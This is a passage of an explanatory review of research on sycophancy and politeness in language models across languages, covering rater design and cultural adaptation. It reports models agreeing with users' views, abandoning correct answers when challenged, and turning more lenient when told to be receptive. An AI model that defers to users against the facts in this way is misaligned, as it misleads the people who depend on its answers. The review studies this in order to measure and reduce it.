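Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested many more languages. They gave six open models opinions on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, in 38 languages. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that supported the user's view and one that refused or disagreed. The models did not write anything. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each model found each reply, using the formula

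S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y is a reply made up of N tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. The formula averages over tokens so that a longer reply doesn't lose merely because of its length. If the agreeing reply had the higher score, the model counted as sycophantic for that prompt.

The table shows how often this happened in three groups of languages. The first group contains 19 languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish and Chinese, and the second contains 14 with less, such as Hindi and Tamil. The third contains five languages, including Khmer and Lao, that are almost absent from the data used to teach models to follow instructions.

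| Model | Plenty of data | Less data | Almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues describe this as a failure of safety training to carry over to neglected languages. They found that agreement with users increased by a similar amount on harmless and dangerous topics.

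But a model that merely understood less would produce similar numbers. If it could not understand the two replies at all, it would favour the agreeing one about half the time, provided that nothing else in the wording tipped the balance. Suppose that Llama understood 57% of the prompts in the most neglected languages and guessed on the rest. With its usual rate of 24.1% on the prompts it understood, its overall rate would be

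0.57 × 24.1% + 0.43 × 50% = 35.2%

which is the rate it had, without any change in its willingness to agree. Guessing can't fully explain the three models whose rates passed 50%, but agreeing replies may repeat more of the user's own words, which would make them easier to predict. The study did not test whether the models understood the prompts, so it cannot separate incomprehension from deference.

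Shah and colleagues also attribute higher sycophancy rates to the way models split words into tokens. Models split words in neglected languages into more tokens, and in models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rates were higher in languages with more tokens per word. But languages with little training text tend to have both problems, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. Shah and colleagues also counted anything between two spaces as a word. Khmer and Lao don't normally put spaces between words, so this method makes their words look extremely long.

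Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, agreed no more often in the group that includes Hindi and Tamil than in the group that includes Spanish. Higher sycophancy in Hindi is therefore not an inevitable result of Hindi manners, and a model with better training in the language can avoid it, at least on this test.

### Not knowing and giving way

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) checked what three models knew by asking them multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer. One challenge was "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." Others appealed to what most people think, expressed doubt, or told the model how much the matter meant to the user. None of the challenges suggested a particular alternative answer.

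A model that drops a correct answer under this pressure knew better and gave way. One that drops a wrong answer may have had little reason to keep it. On 100 questions about common misconceptions, the models gave up correct answers at the following rates:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.3% | 64.3% | 25.6% |
| Spanish | 45.7% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
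| French | 46.5% | 45.9% | 23.8% |
| Russian | 52.6% | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Chinese | 48.1% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Japanese | 47.3% | 10.4% | 23.0% |

Qwen answered the most questions correctly in English (70%) and the fewest in Japanese (60%), yet it gave in to users most often in English and least often in Japanese. Both poor language ability and the Japanese reputation for politeness would suggest the opposite. GPT-5.4 mini did not follow Qwen's pattern. On a second set of questions, from school and university subjects, it gave in most often in Japanese (29.8%).

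The Japanese challenges may have sounded milder than the English ones, which could explain part of Qwen's result. Claude Opus 4.7 translated them, and only two native speakers helped check translations into five languages. But all three models received the same challenges, so translation can't explain why their responses differed so much.

A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem, especially in languages where a model's first answers are more often wrong. Llama changed its answer in 64.6% of trials on the misconceptions, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases its first answer had been wrong. When models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right 40% to 45% of the time.

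### Arabic and two neighbouring languages

Some differences appear between languages that models handle well. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three older models, in six languages, 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The table shows how often the models agreed.

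| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 20.7% | 45.3% | 35.7% |
| Chinese | 8.2% | 17.8% | 42.8% |
| English | 3.1% | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| French | 11.9% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| Portuguese | 5.7% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 24.6% | 34.8% |

All three models agreed more in Arabic than in English. Claude also disagreed more often in Arabic (27% of the time, compared with 4% in English), so it took sides more often. GPT-4o mini never disagreed in Arabic, while Gemini disagreed with more than half of the Arabic prompts.

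Gemini agreed with 123 opinions in Spanish and only seven in Portuguese, although the two languages are closely related and both have plenty of training text. This gap is hard to explain by broad cultural differences, and seems more likely to come from the model's training or the particular translations.

These figures may not measure sycophancy, because the prompts attributed each opinion to one of the user's friends and then asked for the model's stance. A model that agrees may share the opinion, and one that disagrees is contradicting the friend rather than the user. Pairing each opinion with its opposite could have shown whether a model agrees with whatever it reads, but the study did not do this. GPT-4o sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement and neutrality, and the researchers checked its decisions only in English and Arabic.

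Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, compared regional variants within Spanish and within Portuguese. They tested open models on questions about common misconceptions, varying both the user's stated credentials and how sophisticated the user sounded. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to stated credentials. This makes it more plausible that the formal tone of the Hindi prompts caused the effect seen with them.

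Deference also differed significantly between regional variants of the same language. Maraia and colleagues take this as evidence that models absorb local social norms. A model that understands one variety of Spanish will usually understand another, so poor language ability is a less likely explanation here than it is for Khmer. But the researchers also found that each family of models was vulnerable on particular subjects whatever the language, which points more to how developers built the models than to users' culture.

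### Too direct for Persian speakers

The tests so far were concerned with models agreeing too readily. Under taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness, agreeing can be rude. People decline offers they intend to accept, insist on paying after hearing that they need not, and play down compliments. If a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should refuse and insist on paying.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five models on 450 role plays set in situations such as this. Taarof is expected in 70% of the role plays and out of place in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met an expectation the researchers took from books and articles on Persian etiquette. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

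When the situation called for taarof and the prompt was in English, the models behaved appropriately only 34% to 42% of the time. They typically erred by accepting an offer at once, accepting a compliment or making a request too plainly. They did much better when directness was appropriate (76% to 93%). The researchers also gave some of the role plays to 33 people. Native Persian speakers succeeded 81.8% of the time, people who had grown up with Persian as a heritage language 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%.

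A standard politeness detector rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. For example, answering the taxi driver with "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite but does not meet that expectation.

Every model scored higher when the prompts were written in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. The models had therefore learned more about taarof than their English answers showed, even though the English prompts placed the scene in Iran. Further training on Persian text did not help by itself. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with such training, scored slightly lower than the original on the English prompts.

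These results show that a model can learn a culture's manners reasonably well and still fail to apply them. They don't show how an Iranian would want an assistant to correct a factual error, such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because taarof concerns offers, payments and compliments.

### Too hedged in English

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that models writing in English are more guarded than people. They asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) to comment on someone's work, such as a presentation. Each scenario gave the speaker's real opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts, and some told the speaker to be informative, kind or both.

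Both people and models offered more compliments as the number of hearts rose. People also hedged less when they liked the work, but the models kept using hedges and other distancing phrases. This fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that models give advice far more indirectly than people do. Zhao and Hawkins warn that hedged praise may lead listeners to underestimate how impressed the speaker is.

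In a second part of the study, another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the models' in 66% of cases. The preferred replies did not differ significantly from the rejected ones in their mix of politeness strategies, so this result does not support the idea that raters taught the models to hedge. Zhao and Hawkins could not identify what people liked about the models' replies, but they suspect that many picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

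Models can thus seem too direct to Iranians and too indirect to English speakers. The two problems involve different acts, so the same model may hedge an opinion and still accept a free taxi ride. If training gave models one all-purpose style that matches neither group, that would also explain both problems.

### Rival explanations

Five causes could produce differences between languages:

- raters who prefer different manners;
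- conventions in the text that models learn from;
- thin safety training in some languages;
- poor ability in those languages;
- graders that misread indirect disagreement.

Misreading by graders can't explain all the differences. Sattigeri, Pokharel and Agrawal, and Shah and colleagues had models choose between fixed answers or measured the probability of fixed replies, so nobody had to interpret a tactful sentence. Misreading remains a serious possibility in studies where a model classified free text, such as *Pushback in a Haystack*.

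Poor ability in the language is the simplest explanation for the results in Khmer and Lao, but it can't explain why Qwen gave up correct answers most readily in English. Limited safety training is hard to tell apart from poor ability, because developers who neglect a language usually neglect it at every stage. Sarvam-M's training data and its way of splitting words both suited Indian languages, so its good results in those languages don't show which one mattered.

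It is also unclear whether limited training in a language should make a model agree with users more or less. It should agree more if the missing training would have taught it to resist mistaken users, and less if that training would have rewarded agreement, as many preference datasets slightly do. Qwen's firmness in Japanese would fit the second case, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Conventions in the training text explain the indirect corrections in Hindi and Yoruba fairly well, and they explain the improvement on taarof when the prompt is in Persian even better. A separate experiment in English by Zhao and Hawkins provides some further support. Models had to choose a remark such as "It wasn't terrible" from a list of eight, and the researchers tested some models before and after instruction training. The correlation with human choices rose from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 72B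 and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the human pattern was therefore present before instruction training, which is when raters' choices normally enter the process.

Training on preferences can still change how a model handles politeness. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on good and bad replies to taarof situations. Training it on only the good replies improved its results by 21.8%, and training it on pairs of good and bad replies improved them by 42.3%. However, the researchers chose the pairs to fit published accounts of Persian etiquette, and GPT-4 wrote many of the replies. The experiment shows that preference pairs can teach a model a custom, but not that ordinary raters' preferences have done so in any commercial assistant.

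The simplest version of the rater explanation also requires that a company had raters who judged answers in the language concerned. The HH-RLHF and InstructGPT data were almost entirely in English, so models trained on them can hardly have learned from Hindi-speaking raters how to correct someone in Hindi. Companies may collect far more ratings in other languages today, but the cross-language tests include no information about who rated the models' answers.

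### Why the outputs can't identify the raters

Measuring how often an assistant explicitly refutes false claims in each language doesn't show whether raters caused the difference. Suppose two assistants both do so 60% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Hindi. The first was trained on ratings from Hindi speakers who preferred softer corrections. The second was trained without any Hindi ratings and learned to soften corrections from Hindi books and websites.

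Equal results in two languages wouldn't rule out an effect of raters. Hindi text might make a model more indirect while blunt raters push it back towards explicit refutation, and the two effects could cancel out.

Testing a model before and after training on raters' choices would narrow the possibilities. The rates in this table are invented.

| Stage | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
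| After, first case | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After, second case | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

In the first case, preference training made the model less explicit in both languages but did not create the gap between them. In the second, it widened the gap by 15 points.

Even those 15 points might not come from Hindi-speaking raters. English-speaking raters could have rewarded tact in English, and that training could have softened the model's Hindi answers more because it already had more soft phrases in Hindi. The Hindi prompts might also have covered more sensitive subjects. To attribute the change to the raters' background, a company would have to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts and answers, with judgements from different groups of people, and none of the cross-language tests did this.

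## Collecting and using ratings when politeness norms differ

Companies have to choose raters and write instructions for them without knowing how much the raters' politeness norms affect the finished assistant. Researchers have suggested several ways to limit or use that effect, but they have mostly tested them on cultural knowledge, values or moral advice, so the results apply to factual corrections only by analogy.

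### Scoring accuracy and manner separately

The simplest change is to ask raters to score each answer separately for accuracy and courtesy. The company then decides how much each score counts. For example, it could always prefer the more accurate answer and use courtesy only to choose between equally accurate ones. A rater who finds "That is wrong" offensive could then give it a low courtesy score without causing the company to prefer the answer that praises the schoolteacher's claim about the Great Wall.

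This works only if the score for manner doesn't also measure agreement, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, which means using words that show a willingness to engage with another person's view, whether or not one accepts it. Receptive speakers acknowledge the other view, hedge, point out common ground and phrase things positively. Common tests of sycophancy treat several of these habits as warning signs.

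The researchers took replies to people who described quarrels on the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT uses. Every reply in the main comparison told the poster they were in the wrong. The researchers scored each reply for receptiveness and for four signs of sycophancy, three from ELEPHANT (validation, indirectness and acceptance of the poster's framing) and one from Sharma and colleagues (positivity). The receptiveness and sycophancy scores correlated at 0.64. Some correlation is inevitable because both scores count validation and positive wording, but this overlap makes the sycophancy tests hard to interpret. When a language model rewrote the human replies to be more receptive, their sycophancy scores rose sharply, although 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict.

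Isley and colleagues then asked 200 English speakers in the United States to compare original replies with more receptive versions. Rewriting raised the ratings of human replies by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and by 1.66 points among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. It raised the ratings of models' replies by only 0.13 points, probably because most were already fairly receptive.

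The receptiveness score has the opposite flaw. It deducts points for phrases such as "That's not true" and "That's incorrect", so a reply can gain points by making its disagreement less explicit. The score's correlation with people's own ratings of receptiveness was also only 0.48. A company that used it to measure manner could still discourage plain corrections.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale that separates agreement from manner more directly. In the three studies used to develop it, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot. The final scale has eight statements in three groups, which cover uncritical agreement (such as "Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness (such as "Showed excessive flattery") and excitement (such as "Was enthusiastic about the conversation").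 Participants trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust.

That pattern suggests people can tell fawning from agreement. But the scale doesn't measure whether the user was right, so an assistant that correctly agrees that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon would also score high on uncritical agreement. Raters would still need a separate question about accuracy.

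Language models may be worse than people at distinguishing the three. In one of the studies, people rated a deliberately sycophantic chatbot 1.76 points higher than a more challenging one for uncritical agreement, but only 0.42 points higher for excitement. When GPT-4 rated the larger collection of conversations, the gaps were 2.55 points for uncritical agreement and 2.16 for excitement. The two sets of conversations were not identical, but GPT-4 seems to have scored a sycophantic chatbot high on everything.

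Neither paper tested its measure in another language in its main studies. Rehani and colleagues drew some of their statements from definitions in English dictionaries, and the receptiveness score gives its largest bonus to questions that invite the other person to explain. In the Wikipedia ratings described earlier, some kinds of question counted as polite in English but mildly rude in Chinese. Researchers who translate these measures would therefore also have to ask local raters which phrases sound receptive or obsequious, and set the weights again.

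Scoring accuracy and manner separately also requires raters who know the facts. A company could have fact-checkers judge accuracy and ordinary users judge manner, though this would cost more. It would still have to decide how much rudeness to accept in a true answer, but it would make that decision openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

### Balancing the rater pool

A company could also recruit raters in proportion to the people who will use the assistant. If it already has a lopsided dataset, it can reweight it by counting some judgements more than others. The weight for each group is

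w = group's share of users / group's share of judgements

In the invented pool used earlier, 80% of the judgements come from a group that prefers the blunt correction to the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and 20% come from a group that prefers it 40% of the time. If the two groups are equally common among users, each judgement from the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each from the second gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Weighting lowers the correction's win rate from 64% to 55%, which a balanced pool would have produced on average.

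Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few judgements now carry much of the weight. A standard formula for the effective number of judgements divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 judgements in this pool, it gives

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

so the company gets about as much information as it would from 640 equally weighted judgements. The true loss is larger if the 200 judgements come from four busy people, since reweighting then amplifies those four people's habits. Anthropic's survey of its HH-RLHF raters found two Hispanic people among 143. To match the US population, each of their judgements would have to count about 14 times, assuming that everyone did the same amount of work. No formula can make two people represent over 60 million.

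A company could recruit more raters until its pool matched the census on age, race and education, and the pool could still contain too many people who hate blunt answers. The company might do better to ask recruits to rate a few blunt and gentle corrections, then balance the pool so that their preferences match those of its users. It could estimate how common each preference is among users with a survey.

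A more basic objection to balancing the rater pool is that it still produces one label for each pair of responses, which hides how many raters disagreed. Balancing affects which preference the label records, but the other preferences are still left out. A company that keeps every vote, linked to an anonymous code for the rater, can look for these disagreements later and train on them. Publishing the raters' countries of residence, working languages and instructions, and how many judgements each person made, would let outsiders check too. This costs little compared with collecting the ratings, and it is useful even if balance matters less than expected.

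### Training on local judgements

If one label can't suit everyone, a company could train a model on judgements from the people the model is meant to serve. Guo, Naous and colleagues tried this in *CARE* (2025) with 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, mostly on topics such as customs, proverbs and food. Native speakers rated answers from nine language models from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers then trained four smaller models on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question.

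A language model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. On questions about Chinese culture, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.78 to 4.88 and Qwen 2.5 7B from 7.28 to 7.61. In most comparisons, training on CARE helped more than training on general preference data with several times as many pairs. Mistral 7B hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before local preferences can help.

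Much of what the models learned was probably knowledge rather than tact. In one example from the paper, Llama was asked whether it is bad to put 40 yuan in a red envelope, a traditional gift of money. Before training, it replied that this was not necessarily bad. After training, it explained that "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese, so the amount might be inappropriate. Someone who knows this will prefer the second answer however it is worded.

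The main raters were two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people. A second set of raters agreed with them closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, about twice POPQUORN's figure for politeness. This agreement supports the ratings' reliability, but it also reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers wanted collective preferences and so excluded highly sensitive and controversial topics. Two Chinese raters may be enough to establish that 40 yuan is an unlucky gift, but they can't show how Chinese people in general want an assistant to correct them.

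PLURAL starts from representative surveys to avoid relying on so few people, though its preferences come from language models instead of local raters. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. In blind tests in three of those countries, evaluators chose which answer was more typical of their country's values. The table shows how often they chose the PLURAL model's answer, estimated with a regression that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person.

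| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | not tested | 57% (not significant) |

These percentages probably overstate the difference people would notice in ordinary use, because Agarwal and colleagues used 36 prompts on which an automatic scorer had found the largest gaps between the two models. The prompts also asked about dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal or merit-based bonuses, and no evaluator judged how a model corrects a mistake.

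It is also unclear how specific the training was to each country. The versions for the five countries differed from each other far less than the countries did, preserving only about 18% of the variation on a set of nine cultural dimensions. The evaluators compared the Indian version with the original Llama but never with the Japanese version. Indian evaluators may have liked a change that all five versions shared, such as more emphasis on family or duty. Showing them answers from another country's version would have tested this.

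Even with perfect local data, a company would have to decide which local preferences to follow. Some survey respondents think that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL's method turns those opinions into preferred answers. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide what to do with them. Limiting local training to manners would avoid many such conflicts, but the dataset would have to vary an answer's wording while keeping its message the same, which neither CARE nor PLURAL does.

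### Reward models that follow labels

A reward model can also fail to capture the local judgements it learns from. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test that covers ten cultures, each with its own language. For each question, a reward model scores four answers and succeeds if it gives the highest score to the one that fits the culture. The best model succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and models did worst on questions about values.

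To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures in four ways. One replaced the cultural content but kept the culture's name. The other three kept the content but removed the culture's name, changed the answer's language or rephrased it. If a reward model judges customs well, its scores should change a lot when the content changes and hardly at all otherwise. Three of the ten reward models did this, including the best of each type tested, while the other seven showed the opposite pattern.

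A reward model with this weakness might score an answer highly because it mentions Japan or is in Japanese, even if Japanese readers would find it inappropriate. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to start its corrections with remarks about Japanese courtesy without learning how to correct a Japanese user courteously. The weakness probably carries over to trained assistants, because reward models with better CARB scores also produced assistants that did better on other cultural tests.

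As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write down cultural criteria before judging. With this method, the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another reward model of the same size, which also reasons before judging, rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on the same data. Much of the first model's gain may therefore have come from the data.

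To measure politeness, the test would have to reward sensitivity to changes in tone and penalise sensitivity to country names. It now counts sensitivity to rephrasing as a fault, which makes sense when the question is whether four is an unlucky number. But the worksheet's blunt and gentle corrections are rephrasings of the same fact, and a reward model that has learned tact should score them differently.

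### Adapting to the person

People within a country disagree about manners, so an assistant could adapt to each user rather than to each country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied conflicts between personal preference and local custom. In one example, a user who values honesty asks whether to correct a colleague in public, in a place where people expect indirect feedback.

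The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 such situations, set in various countries. For each one, participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing. The gap between the two answers was modest overall, and the country where the situation was set predicted the answers best.

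Participants agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. As a possible explanation, Borah and colleagues cite earlier findings that people see more variety in their own group than in others. For example, outsiders may share a simple idea of how Indians behave because they don't know the exceptions that Indians do. This complicates giving an assistant one rule per country, because the people each rule describes are the least likely to agree on it.

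The study provides limited evidence about corrections. It used mostly English text, offered only two choices in each situation, and had GPT-4o invent the personal preferences. Most of the situations concerned etiquette, such as tipping or eating before the host. The study also asked people how they would behave, not how they would like an assistant to treat them.

An assistant doesn't have to choose between group and individual completely. It could start with a group's average preference and give it less weight as it learns about the user:

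estimate = (n × x + m × g) / (n + m)

Here x is the share of the user's own choices that favoured plain corrections, n is the number of those choices, g is the group's share, and m is the number of personal choices that the group's share counts as. Suppose g is 40% and m is 5. If the user has chosen the plain version in four cases out of five, the estimate is 60%. If he has chosen it in 16 out of 20, the estimate is 72%, and the group's share has much less influence. The user could also state a preference in the settings.

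An assistant's starting estimate of what a user considers polite can do harm if it relies on stereotypes. The assistant usually knows only the user's language or location, and both are poor guides to manners. A person who writes in Korean, for example, may have lived in Texas for years. An assistant that assumes people who write in Hindi prefer hints, even out of respect, may give them a vaguer and less informative warning about a medicine than it gives people who ask in English.

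Models already seem to make assumptions of this kind. The models Borah and colleagues tested favored personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and custom more often in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Telling the models a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably bring their answers closer to those of similar people. It reduced the average error for Qwen and OLMo but raised it for DeepSeek from 0.092 to 0.128.

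Ignoring culture is also a problem because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a model that doesn't account for group differences erases real variation. It would probably treat everyone according to the habits most common in its training data. A group average may therefore be a reasonable first guess about tone if the assistant drops it as soon as the user shows a different preference, but it is a poor reason to leave out a fact.

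Personal adaptation also makes it easy for an assistant to become sycophantic, because users can teach it never to contradict them. Developers could let users choose how the assistant corrects them but not whether it does. This works only if the assistant can change its wording without changing its message.

### Whether wording and content can be separated

According to one view, local norms should govern only the wording of a correction. An assistant would tell users in both Seoul and Tel Aviv that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from space, in whatever tone people there find acceptable. Everyone would then get the same facts, and companies wouldn't have to decide which cultures want to hear the truth. This view also fits the study of Chinese and American students, who differed over how to correct a professor but agreed that saying nothing was worse.

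Isley and colleagues provide some evidence that models can follow such a rule. They gave models each quarrel twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, then checked which version led the model to blame the poster more. A score of 0.5 means the change made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model favoured the poster when the story was in the poster's own words. They tried to make models more receptive in two ways, by instructing them directly and by having them write an answer first and then reword it without changing the judgement.

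| Model | No change | Instruction to be receptive | Judgement first, then rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The direct instruction shifted both models' verdicts towards the poster. Rewording a finished answer made the replies much more receptive but barely changed the verdicts. A company that wants an assistant to suit local manners should therefore be wary of simply asking for politeness, since this may also make the assistant more lenient.

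The opposing view is that wording and content can't always be separated, because a correction has to be understood. A hint such as "You may want to check the line about the Moon" contains no false statement, but the teacher may not realise it is a correction. The earlier studies of tactful evaluations and indirect pushback suggest that readers often miss such hints.

The experiments on receptive rewriting don't resolve this objection. A language model checked whether each rewrite kept the original verdict, and its instructions counted a softer "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict. Participants judged which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, but nobody tested what a poster would understand from the reply. Someone in the middle of a quarrel might miss the criticism and remember only the sympathy.

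People who want local norms to govern only wording can accept much of this by defining content as what the reader understands. An assistant could then use the most courteous wording that still gets the correction across. To find that wording, researchers would show several versions to speakers of each language, then ask how polite each one was and whether the claim being corrected was true. If 90% of readers in one place understand a hint and only 50% do in another, the assistant could hint in the first place and speak plainly in the second, so that both groups learn the same fact.

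This test would sometimes favour wording that local raters dislike. If readers understand a correction only when it is blunt, the company has to choose between courtesy and understanding, and it can't decide on the raters' preference for hints alone, because readers miss the hints. Considering how much harm a missed correction would do could help it decide. Missing a correction about the Great Wall does little harm, while missing one about a drug dose could kill someone.

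The test also works only when there is a fact that readers can get right or wrong. When a user asks whether he was wrong to contradict his father at dinner, local norms affect the answer itself as well as its tone. An assistant that gave the same answer to users in Seoul and Tel Aviv might be applying one culture's idea of a good son to both. In the experiment on moral advice, participants disagreed even within a single country. When the top Reddit comment and the model both blamed the poster, participants still judged the poster not to be in the wrong 27% of the time.
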